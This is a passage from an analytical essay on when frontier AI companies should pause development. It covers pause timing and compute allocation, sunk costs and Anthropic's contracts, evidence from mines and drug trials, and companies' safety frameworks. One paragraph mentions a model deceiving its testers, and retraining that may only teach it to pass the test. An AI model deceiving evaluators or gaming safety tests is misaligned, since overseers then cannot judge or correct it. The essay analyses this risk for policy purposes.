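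A late pause also requires the company to know where it is in the takeoff. With safety research at its usual share, starting the pause in month 17 instead of month 15 makes it harmful rather than helpful. This is a serious problem for Alexander's argument that safety-minded companies should save their lead until AI is about to become dangerous. At full speed, the hazard also passes Gan's ceiling in month 13.1, and a later pause can't undo that.

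### When the freed computing power goes to customers

A paused company could earn more by using its spare computing power to serve customers. The AI Futures Project suggests this as a stopgap because a government could enforce it easily. Inspectors would not have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is often difficult.

But the company would give up most of the safety benefit. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause with all computing power going to customers lowers the risk from 75 to 63 percent, even with the best starting date. A pause that moves research computing power to safety lowers the risk to 20 percent if the company then resumes research with its usual share of computing power.

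A company can also reduce the risk without pausing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers plans that take computing power for safety research from customers rather than from capability research. The best plan starts with more than a third of computing power in safety research and returns to the usual 5 percent halfway through the capability range. It lowers the risk to 51 percent without using any of the company's lead, but customers lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the takeoff period. A constant safety share with the same loss to customers leaves the risk at 58 percent. Starting high works better because early knowledge protects against more of the danger and customers lose less while models are still weak.

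If the computing power comes from capability research instead, the final model arrives 0.11 months later for each percentage point taken. The delay gives safety research more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. In the main case, capability research should give up computing power only if customers could use less than 63.5 percent of all computing power once the final model is finished.

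If research uses more than 64 percent of computing power at the start, it should give up as much of that power as customers can use. Anthropic may be in this position. In the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, although that share includes free users and internal use as well as research.

Gan also warns against counting extra service to customers as a gain from slowing down. In one version of the model, customers receive 93 percent of computing power during a late slowdown but only 45 percent after the final model is finished. That drop is the only reason delay seems to make up for its own losses and the best two-stage plan appears to cut the risk to 39 percent. If the company gives customers as much as they can use after the takeoff, the best two-stage plan leaves a risk of 51 or 52 percent.

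### Would very low risk take many years?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. America's lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary too. Lifland and Gan disagree less than Gan's figure of 8 percent after one year of delay suggests.

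Suppose a company pauses at the start, keeps safety research at its usual share and then follows its original path. Gan's formula puts the risk at 40 percent after a one-year pause, 18 percent after two years, 8 percent after three and 3 percent after five. If safety research were half as productive and full speed were just as dangerous, reaching 8 percent would take about seven years. "Learn, then replay" needs only one year of delay because it fits more than six years of ordinary safety research into 30 months.

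The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether more computing power can speed up safety research that much. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing some of the work. No experiment has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, so Gan's scenario can't settle the disagreement. The scenario does show that a year's lead is enough only under fairly optimistic assumptions, and 8 percent is still a large risk.

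Pausing only part of the work delays progress much less than pausing all of it. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, delaying a model's main training run by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A rule requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

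Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. A successful agreement would extend the life of the option, because companies could wait without a rival catching up. If the attempt failed, the companies would have used up part of their lead, but they would keep whatever they had learned about safety during the pause.

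## Do past spending and signed commitments change the answer?

Money a company has already spent should not affect whether it pauses, and neither should bills it must pay either way. Contracts can still make a pause more expensive, because a company that can't cancel them saves less by stopping. They also matter if the company might run out of money during the pause.

### Four kinds of cost

| Cost | Example | Effect on the decision |
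|---|---|---|
| Spent and gone | Last year's training runs | None |
| Owed whatever the company does | Minimum payments to a cloud provider | None, if the company can pay |
| Owed only if the company continues | Chips rented at short notice | Favours stopping |
| Recoverable through another use | Chips that could serve other customers | Favours stopping |

Suppose the company in the launch example, with p = 5 percent, has spent 500 developing the model and owes 200 for a data centre.

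| Costs included | Launch | Pause | Abandon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future gains and losses only | 45 | 60.5 | 0 |
| Also the 500 already spent | −455 | −439.5 | −500 |
| Also the 200 owed in any case | −655 | −639.5 | −700 |

Pausing is worth 15.5 more than launching in every row. Experiments suggest that people often continue a project because of what they have already spent on it, but launching this model would not recover any of the 500.

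Recoverable costs do affect the choice. At p = 20 percent, pausing is worth 17 and abandoning the model is worth 0. If the company could earn 30 from the chips it had reserved for the model, but only by abandoning it, then abandoning would be worth 30. Pausing would be worth 24.2, which is the original 17 plus a 24 percent chance that the model fails its test and the company collects the 30. The company should therefore abandon the model immediately.

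### The cost of a pause

At p = 5 percent, pausing is worth 75.5 before subtracting its cost, and launching is worth 45. Pausing is therefore better only if it costs less than 30.5.

The example puts that cost at 15, which might be 25 in lost income minus the 10 the company saves by not renting chips during the pause. If the company has signed a rental contract it can't cancel, it saves nothing and the pause costs 25.

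| During the pause, the company | Cost of the pause | Value of pausing at p = 5% | Pause if p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops paying for idle chips | 15 | 60.5 | 3.1% and 25.9% |
| Keeps paying for idle chips | 25 | 50.5 | 4.3% and 22.4% |
| Keeps paying and loses customers worth 10 | 35 | 40.5 | 5.6% and 19.0% |
| Does both, but earns 12 by using the chips for other customers | 23 | 52.5 | 4.1% and 23.1% |

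In the third row, the company should launch at p = 5 percent. If it can find other customers for the chips, it should pause again.

Before signing, a company should therefore consider the chance of a pause. Suppose a year's computing power costs 10 under a binding contract and 12 under one that the company can cancel for free, so the option to stop costs an extra 2. If the company would have no other use for the chips during a pause, the flexible contract is cheaper on average when the chance of a year-long pause is above one in six.

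### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic's past losses are small compared with the spending it has committed to. By Mowshowitz's figures, it had used up about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised by its October filing. By early November, its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

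*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of this total comes with a right to terminate or depends on conditions that suppliers have not yet met. The remaining amount, roughly $682 billion, is neither terminable nor conditional. Anthropic can't simply choose to cancel all of the $213.8 billion, because some of it falls away only if a supplier fails to get financing, buildings or permits. Almost none of it would help with a pause next year. Of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic expects to pay in the twelve months after September 2026, only $4.3 billion is conditional or terminable.

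Anthropic has committed to minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If Anthropic uses less computing power than it promised to buy from Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can cancel Microsoft capacity only if Microsoft breaks the contract or has not delivered the capacity.

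Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are more flexible. They cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can end them on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027. A pause would save money on them only if it lasted longer than three months. The savings could then be large, but ending the contracts would free the chips for a competitor. SpaceX told its investors that it can use its computing power for its own AI, such as Grok 5, as well as rent it out (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would have to weigh the rent it saved against a higher chance that a rival launched during the pause.

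In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic also bought $5 billion of short-term computing power, at a much higher price than under its long contracts. During a pause, it could switch research chips to serving customers and let the short-term contracts lapse, which would cut its most expensive rent first. It could switch only a limited number of chips, because paying customers account for only about a quarter of its spending on computing power and would have to use almost four times as much to fill all of it.

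### Leases and ageing chips

When a company decides whether to keep its chips, the relevant loss in value is the fall in their resale price from now on, not the depreciation in its accounts. Suppose a company bought chips for 100 and could sell them for 60 today or 45 in a year. It can't recover the first 40 either way. Keeping the chips idle for a year would cost 15, which the company could avoid by selling now. Its accounts might show a yearly depreciation charge of 20, but that charge only spreads the purchase price over five years.

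Anthropic has so far owned little equipment. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and by June had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Some of its power deals run for 20 years, but its chip leases run for about five. Leaving chips idle for a year would waste a fifth of a five-year lease's term, and probably more than a fifth of its value, because chips earn less once newer ones are available. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, list these short replacement cycles among the industry's medium-term risks.

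Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic is starting to buy some chips itself. It could sell them if it abandoned a project, but it would bear any fall in their price. For some sites, it also secures the building and power early and orders chips only when it is surer of its needs. That keeps part of the decision open, although Anthropic still has to pay for the building.

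### When past spending is relevant

R. Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that a rational person often has good reason to take past spending into account, because it can provide information about a project, affect the person's reputation or leave less money for other things.

Past spending can give a company evidence for quitting or for continuing. In Pindyck's two-phase example, a company that has spent $1 without finishing learns that it must spend another $4, so it should quit. Similarly, an AI company that has spent heavily on safety training and still sees deception has learned that the problem is hard. Spending on capabilities may instead have shown that the model is valuable. The company should already have used this evidence to estimate p and the value of a launch, so if it adds the spending as a separate reason to continue, it counts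 the same evidence twice.

Reputation also matters for AI companies. Customers who build products on a company's models want to know that better versions will follow, and a record of dropping projects might drive them away. Anthropic's suppliers rely on its promise to pay when they borrow to build data centres. If a pause made their lenders nervous, new computing power could arrive later or cost more. But a company that stops when it said it would gains a reputation for keeping its word, which could make rivals more willing to match the next pause. All of these effects belong in the estimated cost of the pause, and their size depends little on how much the company has already spent.

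Tight finances are the most important of the three reasons for a company with large commitments. A bill cancels out of the comparison only if the company can pay it under every choice. Suppose a pause might bankrupt the company, so that it never launches the model. With b as the chance of bankruptcy, pausing at p = 5 percent is worth

−15 + 75.5(1 − b)

This is more than the 45 from launching if b is below about 20 percent. A company with weak finances can therefore have a real reason to launch, but that reason reflects its owners' interests. The public may not lose much from a bankruptcy if a rival takes over the company's chips and customers.

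Anthropic's finances don't put it in that position now. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. A year at that rate would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the $69.8 billion due for computing and infrastructure, even before salaries and other costs. But Sean counts $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, and the stock offering on November 19 raised about $80 billion more, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

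A one-year pause therefore looks affordable if most customers stay. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic could limit the damage by continuing to sell its existing models, if they are safe enough. A pause of several years would be much harder to finance, because the company signed its compute contracts expecting rapid growth.

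### What investors expect

Anthropic's investors also expect that growth. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 to $450 billion in 2030, at least five times the current yearly rate. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. The shares sold for $83 two days later, and investors valued the company at about $1.75 trillion on the first day of trading.

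A long pause would probably lower Anthropic's share price, but the company would not have to give back the money it raised. Most of the fall would reflect lost future profits, which the cost of the pause already includes, so subtracting the fall as well would count those profits twice. The extra cost is that Anthropic would get less for any new shares it sold, and the shares it uses to pay staff would be worth less.

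Investors may have already priced in some of this risk. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public-benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Those who already expected an occasional pause would have less reason to sell when one came.

### Staff who can leave

A company can't recover the money it spent on recruiting and training its staff, and it stops paying their salaries if they resign. Their knowledge is still useful during a pause if they move to safety research, but they can also leave and take that knowledge to a rival.

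The essay *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that employees' likely opposition gives companies a strong incentive never to pause. A pause would most affect the people who make frontier models more capable. They often have high status and long-standing connections in the company, so they could rally colleagues against a pause. The essay points to OpenAI, where staff threatened to leave together after the board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. If such people join competitors, they speed up work there and may bring more companies to the dangerous stage of development.

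In the launch example, staff departures can be expensive enough to change the decision. Launching is worth 45. With a rival in the race, pausing is worth 60.5 − 106.5q, where q is the chance that the rival launches during the pause. At q = 10 percent, pausing is worth 49.9, so the company should pause. If departing staff help the rival enough to raise q to 15 percent, pausing is worth 44.5, so the company should launch. If the company could prevent those departures by spending 3 on pay and other incentives, pausing would be worth 46.9 and would again be better than launching.

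The essay proposes warning staff early, for example by running an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause. It also suggests keeping a current plan for reorganising the company and offering unhappy employees paid leave, possibly for several years. Companies could also agree to pause together, which would leave fewer places where departing staff could continue the same work.

Readers of the essay also suggested giving each employee a "pause role", a safety project to join if capability research stops. Another proposal was to pay staff mainly in money that keeps its value during a pause, and to buy back shares they already hold. If a pause cut the share price by a fifth, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $1 million, while one paid the same amount in cash would lose nothing. This would take more cash, so the company should make the change while it has plenty.

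Paid leave may not work for long. One reader argued that it keeps scarce experts away from competitors only until newcomers learn the same skills, or until AI can do the research itself. Another argued that moving people to other work should be easier than it sounds, because software companies often move staff between very different teams, though rarely their biggest teams. The staff who run servers or prepare data could also carry on much as before. The company would mainly have to find new projects for a fairly small number of researchers, many of whom probably already have ideas for safety work.

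## Do companies abandon projects when the models say they should?

When companies can see a clear price or test result, they mostly close losing projects as the models predict. They are more likely to keep a losing project going too long when the managers who decide have plenty of money and no other project to turn to. The evidence comes mainly from gold mines, cancer drugs and laboratory experiments.

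### Gold mines

Gold mines fit the exit model well because every owner sees the same gold price and can close a mine without giving it up. In *When are real options exercised?*, Moel and Tufano (1999) followed 285 North American mines from 1988 to 1997. They estimated the chance that each mine would be open in a given year using a probit model, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes.

Gold fell from about $470 to $330 an ounce between 1988 and 1993, and the share of mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 percent. The price then recovered through late 1995, but few mines reopened, which is the hysteresis that Dixit's model predicts. An average mine had a 91.5 percent chance of being open if it had been open the year before, and a 16 percent chance if it had been closed.

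Some of the mines listed as closed may have been permanently abandoned. In the United States, abandoning a mine apparently triggers a duty to clean up the site, so owners have a reason to call a closure temporary. But when Moel and Tufano removed 46 mines that had produced nothing for at least two years, the results barely changed.

The effect of volatility is the best evidence that owners were doing more than adding up expected profits, because an owner who recalculated the NPV every year and closed the mine when it turned negative would ignore volatility. When the gold price was more volatile than usual by one standard deviation, an open mine's chance of staying open rose slightly, from 91.5 to 94 percent. The real-options model also predicts that volatility should discourage reopening, but the estimate for closed mines was not statistically significant. Moel and Tufano, who published the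 study in 2002, still judged the model a useful description of what owners do.

Owners were more likely to keep a mine open if their other mines were cheap to run, which does not fit the model. The chance that a mine stayed open was 96.2 percent when the owner's other mines had average costs, and 92.6 percent when those mines cost one standard deviation more to run. Distant mines mattered as much as mines in the same state, so shared equipment is probably not the reason. Moel and Tufano suspect that the pattern reflects how companies divide money among their mines.

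Share prices provide indirect evidence that companies do quit. Li, James and colleagues explain in their review that liquidation value would add nothing to a share price if investors thought the company would never liquidate, while each extra dollar of liquidation value would add exactly one dollar if liquidation were certain. Berger, Ofek and Swary's *Investor valuation of the abandonment option* (1996) found a stronger link between liquidation value and share prices for firms that were more likely to be in financial trouble.

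A British follow-up with the same main title, *Investor Valuation of the Abandonment Option*, studied businesses that companies sold between 1985 and 1991. It found that investors price the option to abandon imperfectly, because only the company knows what a buyer would pay. Investors evidently expect some companies to stop, but share prices don't show whether those companies stop at the right time.

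### Drug companies with nothing else to develop

A new drug goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly tests safety, phase II also tests whether the drug works, and phase III repeats the test on a much larger group. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) studies 235 cancer drugs that entered phase I between 1990 and 2002. It compares mature companies with early-stage ones, defined as those with revenue of at most $30 million a year.

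Let p be the chance that phase II succeeds, X the value of a success, I the cost of the trial and A what the company could get for the drug if it stopped. Shareholders want the trial to go ahead if

pX − I ≥ A

A manager who would lose a job or years of specialised knowledge by stopping also counts a private benefit b, and goes ahead if

pX − I + b ≥ A

For example, if X is 200, I is 20 and A is 5, shareholders want the trial only if its chance of success is at least 12.5 percent. A manager with a private benefit b of 10 would run it with a chance as low as 7.5 percent. Guedj and Scharfstein note that b could also represent excessive optimism.

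Senior executives at a mature company choose among several drugs and have less reason to favour a particular one. If an early-stage company stops developing its only drug, its managers may have no company left to run. We would therefore expect them to advance weak drugs more often than executives at mature companies do, especially when they have enough cash to do so without asking investors.

| Sponsor | Drugs in phase I | Reached phase II within two years | Of those, reached phase III within three years |
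|---|---|---|---|
| Mature company | 139 | 45.3% | 34.9% |
| Early-stage, less than $30 million in cash | 55 | 50.9% | 25.0% |
| Early-stage, more cash | 41 | 75.6% | 3.2% |

The cash-rich early-stage companies took 31 drugs into phase II and only one of them into phase III. Tumours shrank in about 6 percent of patients in early-stage companies' phase II trials, compared with 12 percent in mature companies' trials.

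The prospect of bigger successes doesn't appear to justify the worse odds that small companies accepted. Their drugs were no more novel than mature companies' drugs by Guedj and Scharfstein's measure, and adjusting for market size made no difference. The few that reached the market also sold less, averaging $12.7 million in their first year compared with $99.7 million for mature companies' drugs.

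Reluctance to stop can't be the whole explanation. The early-stage companies probably also started with weaker drugs, because only 8 percent of all their drugs reached phase III, compared with 16 percent at mature companies. If they had started with equally good drugs and simply advanced more of the weak ones, their share would have been at least as large. A shortage of money for phase III is a less likely reason for the lower share, because the companies with the least cash advanced more of their phase II drugs than those with more.

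Having other projects seems to have opposite effects in the two industries. Mining companies with other good mines kept weak ones open longer, while drug companies with other candidates dropped weak ones sooner. This may be because a mining company can run all its mines at once and cover one mine's losses with another's profits, whereas a drug company has to choose between weak candidates and better ones for the next trial. In both industries, spare money made it easier to carry on.

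### When a rival's project fails

A company can also learn from a competitor's failure, without anyone inside the company having to admit to a failure of their own. The failure leaves a bigger market for the remaining companies, but it may also mean the technology doesn't work. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) measured which effect is stronger, using phase II drug projects from 1997 to 2014. The difference-in-differences method compares the change in the abandonment rate after a competitor's failure with the change over the same stage of development in projects without such news.

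| The failed project had | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own projects |
|---|---|
| The same technology and the same disease | More than doubled |
| The same technology and a different disease | Rose by 18% |
| A different technology and the same disease | No change on average |

The bad news about the technology therefore outweighed the gain from losing a competitor. For example, after Incyte announced in 2018 that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug, and Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three trials of another. Bristol-Myers Squibb ended its trials even though it had obtained the drug in a $1.25 billion acquisition, which was a sunk cost.

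Krieger estimates that if companies had not learned from news about their rivals, they would have run 3.7 percent more quarters of phase II trials, at a cost of more than $2 billion. Companies reacted less to every kind of news about rivals when their own projects were in phase III. By then they have a lot of their own data, which is a good reason to give less weight to rivals' data, but they may also be more attached to the project.

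Krieger describes "zombie projects" that never advance but that the company never officially ends. In the sample, companies that had developed at least ten drugs officially ended 33 percent of their phase II projects, and smaller companies ended 29 percent. The weakness that Guedj and Scharfstein found in small companies therefore doesn't show up as a much lower rate of official endings.

Companies also copy each other in deciding when to start projects. Decaire, Gilje and Taillard (2020), in *Real Option Exercise*, found that other firms' decisions were about as useful as standard factors, such as volatility, in explaining when a firm used its option to invest.

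### Experiments on escalation of commitment

Psychologists use the term escalation of commitment for putting more money or effort into a failing course of action because of an earlier commitment to it. Researchers can test for it more directly with experiments than with field data, because they can give every participant the same prospects and change only the history.

Barry Staw ran the classic experiment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), with 240 business students. Half chose which of a company's two divisions would get $10 million for research, and the rest learned that someone else had chosen. Each student then saw results showing that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had made the choice themselves and seen it fail gave the chosen division about $13 million on average. The other three groups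 gave it an average of between $8 million and $9.5 million.

Staw's explanation was that people want to justify a decision that went wrong. If they had just believed more in the division they chose, they should also have given it more money when it did well, but they gave it only about $9 million.

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer studied how money already spent affects decisions in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). In one question, an airline has spent most of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar can't detect. The project is 90 percent complete when a competitor starts selling a better plane. Of 48 people, 41 would have spent the last $1 million. When the question presented the $1 million as the start of a new project, only 10 of 60 would have spent it.

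The two versions differ in remaining cost as well as sunk cost, because finishing a nearly complete plane costs less than building one from scratch. In 1993, Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separated the amount already spent from how close a project was to completion, and found that only closeness to completion affected people's choices. A low cost to finish can be a good reason to continue, as it was for Cleveland Electric's nearly complete nuclear plant at average costs.

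Arkes and Blumer's theatre experiment avoids this problem. They gave a discount to randomly chosen season-ticket buyers. Those who paid the full $15 went to about 4.1 plays in the first half of the season, and those who got a discount went to about 3.3. The difference disappeared in the second half, so the effect of the price seems to have worn off within months.

Later experiments have found smaller effects or none:

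- *Many Labs* (2014), a large replication project, asked more than 6,000 people in 36 groups whether they would go to a football game in freezing weather. People were somewhat keener to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it was free.
- J. Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek (1993) ran seven comparisons with 365 people, including repeats of an earlier study, and found little evidence of escalation.
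- Daniel Friedman and colleagues (2007) had people play a computer game in which they dug for treasure and could pay to move to another island. The cost of reaching an island had only a small and erratic effect on how long they stayed.

Personal responsibility and past spending can therefore distort decisions, but no experiment has measured how much they distort a company's. Most participants were students with nothing at stake. Executives have more experience and advice, but they also have careers and reputations to protect.

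Christine Denison's *Real Options and Escalation of Commitment* (2009) found that people who evaluated a project using both real options and NPV were later less committed to it when it did badly than people who had used NPV alone. Denison attributes this to the first group having thought from the start about abandoning the project. If so, a real-options analysis could be useful even when a company can't calculate the option's value accurately.

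### Error or patience?

An outsider who doesn't know how volatile a company expects its revenue to be may not be able to tell whether it is keeping a losing project by mistake or for good reason. In the earlier exit example, with running costs of 10, the company should close when revenue falls to 6.1 if volatility is 20 percent, or to 3.8 if volatility is 40 percent. A company that closes at 5 has therefore waited too long in the first case and closed too early in the second.

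Moel and Tufano also point out that if managers keep a mine open because they hate firing people, an economist can treat that reluctance as another cost of closing, and the model will still fit. A delay alone therefore can't show that managers are behaving irrationally.

Experiments have the same difficulty. Li, James and colleagues describe a series of experiments by Bragger and colleagues (1998) in which people ran a simulated marketing business. People whose results varied more took longer to quit and invested more often. Real-options theory predicts this, but escalation researchers have also found that people persist when feedback is ambiguous.

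Under real-options theory, uncertainty should make companies slower both to start projects and to stop them, whereas escalation affects only projects they have already begun. Looking at both decisions can therefore help separate the two explanations. The gold mines clearly support only the real-options prediction about stopping, since volatility clearly delayed closing but had no clear effect on reopening.

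Another way is to look for influences that should be irrelevant, such as who made the original decision, and see how the delayed projects turned out. The drug study is the best example, because the companies most willing to continue got the worst results. The mining study is weaker on this point, because companies with profitable mines elsewhere may have kept bad mines open too long, but companies without them may have run out of money and closed good mines too soon.

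Even the outcome can take decades to become clear. In 2016, Eli Lilly's Alzheimer's drug solanezumab failed in a trial that many companies saw as a test of whether removing amyloid plaques from the brain would help patients. Some research teams carried on, and Biogen's elenbecestat, which was meant to reduce the plaques, failed in 2019. Stopping all such research would have looked sensible then. But in 2023 and 2024, US regulators approved two other drugs that clear the plaques and modestly slow the disease, one of them Lilly's.

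### When nobody has defined failure

Adner and Levinthal's objection, that managers can keep changing a project that has no expiry date, applies most strongly to projects like these. A team whose product misses its target can change the design, then look for different customers, then give the project a new purpose. Each change may be reasonable, but the team never reaches a point where the project has failed. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) restates Adner and Levinthal's conditions for a real option as a credible right, a limit on losses and a meaningful later decision about whether to use it.

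The two-stage product at the start of this discussion shows how reliable the decision to stop has to be. It was worth −21.8 if the company had to finish it and +5.5 if the company always stopped after bad news. If s is the chance that the managers really do stop after bad news, the project is worth

−21.8 + 27.3s

This is positive only if s is above 80 percent, so a company that stops two thirds of its failing projects should not have started this one.

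Rita McGrath, Walter Ferrier and Aubrey Mendelow replied in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* (2004) that Adner and Levinthal had defined real options too narrowly. As Li, James and colleagues summarise their view, an investment is a real option if it creates the right to make later decisions. On this view, the freedom to find a new use for a project is part of its value. Pfizer's sildenafil, for example, was a disappointing treatment for angina before it became Viagra, and a strict abandonment rule based on the angina trials would have ended its development.

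In another reply published that year, Bruce Kogut and Nalin Kulatilaka put more weight on market prices as an outside check on managers' valuations. That check is more useful to a mine owner than to a research team, because the team's project has no market price.

Both sides agree that flexibility can be valuable, but they disagree about whether a company can keep its goals open and still abandon a project on time. McGrath and colleagues have the stronger case when a company can lose only a limited research budget, because one success like Viagra can pay for many failures. Adner and Levinthal's warning matters more when continuing could cause serious harm, because another year of looking for a good use then prolongs that risk.

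### From mines and drugs to misaligned models

This evidence is hard to apply to AI companies mainly because misalignment has neither a market price nor an agreed endpoint. A mine owner can check the gold price every morning, and a cancer trial measures whether tumours shrink. Even the cash-rich drug companies that advanced too many candidates took only one past phase II within three years. They were slow to stop, but they had a result that was hard to dispute, and the next trial would cost much more.

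An AI company that finds a model deceiving its testers can usually explain the result in several ways, and some of the explanations will be correct. The prompt may have been misleading, or the model may have believed it was in a simulation. The company can also retrain the model and test it again. It may then treat the new version as a different model to which the old failure doesn't apply, even if the retraining only taught the model to pass the test. Adner and Levinthal worried about this kind of moving target.

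The evidence on cash and alternatives is mixed for AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI depend mostly on one line of models, so they resemble the early-stage drug companies more than Google does. But they already have products to sell, and dropping one new model would not end either company. Google's other businesses could make it easier to drop a model, or they could fund a bad one, as profitable mines did.

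Krieger's results suggest that a serious failure at one AI company could influence the others, because they train their models in similar ways. The effect would probably be weaker than in medicine, where companies have to register their trials and a drug that doesn't work is bad for its owner. A misaligned model, by contrast, may still be profitable, and most of the harm could fall on other people.

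A company's willingness to abandon a model that fails its test also affects whether it should pause at all. In the launch example, pausing was worth 60.5 at a 5 percent probability of misalignment, assuming that the company abandoned any model that failed. If it instead explains away a share k of the failures and launches those models anyway, pausing is worth 60.5 − 30.5k.

| Probability of misalignment | Pause and accept every failure | Pause and explain away half | Best choice without a pause | Pausing is better if k is below |
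|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60.5 | 45.3 | Launch (45) | 51% |
| 10% | 46 | 10.5 | Abandon (0) | 65% |
| 20% | 17 | −59 | Abandon (0) | 11% |

If a company thinks its model is 20 percent likely to be misaligned and expects to explain away more than about one failure in nine, it should abandon the model without running the test. It could lower k, the share of failures it explains away, by writing down beforehand which results would end the project and by giving the decision to someone who didn't choose or build the model. Staw's and Denison's experiments support both steps, but neither involved a company with billions of dollars at stake.

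## What have AI companies promised and done when warning signs appeared?

Leading AI companies have promised to pause in some circumstances, but most of these promises leave the decision to them. When warning signs appeared in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work for a few weeks, and OpenAI shelved one planned release. Neither company stopped developing stronger models. The halts were too short and cost the companies too little money to show how dangerous they think their models are.

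### What Anthropic promised

In 2023 Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The company promised to pause training and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

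Anthropic dropped this general promise in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* described the commitment as gone, but version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still commits the company to delay in two cases:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model like its own. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
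- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if automated AI research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic has not committed to any delay for models below that level.

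Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Neither commitment covers the case that worries Anthropic most, a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic can't have clear evidence of a safe lead in a close race, and one careless competitor is enough to cancel its duty to match the others' precautions. If four competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of having strong precautions, the chance that all four had them would be only about 41 percent.

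Anthropic also has no duty to delay when the evidence is ambiguous. In the launch example with a rival, pausing is better than launching if the chance that the rival launches in the meantime is below about 15 percent. If "clear evidence" means being 95 percent sure that the rival won't launch, Anthropic has no duty to delay when the chance of a rival launch is 10 percent, even though pausing is the better choice.

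In April, Anthropic added that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. That sentence, which is still in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), allows a pause in a close race but does not require one.

### What other companies promised

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says that by default it will not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model at the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI may lower these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

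Therefore, if the evidence about rivals is ambiguous, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place, but Anthropic has no duty to delay. OpenAI's rule also depends on its leaders' judgment, though, because they can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework.

Google DeepMind's clause is looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company says that whether it adopts the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. It doesn't specify how many must do so or what evidence would count.

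*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice among the other eleven on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

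Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and often didn't make clear who would decide. Several measured their risk against competitors' risk, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. All the companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

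The law puts little pressure on companies to keep these promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. Stelling and colleagues also note that it isn't clear what counts as a violation.

### August: two companies suspend some training

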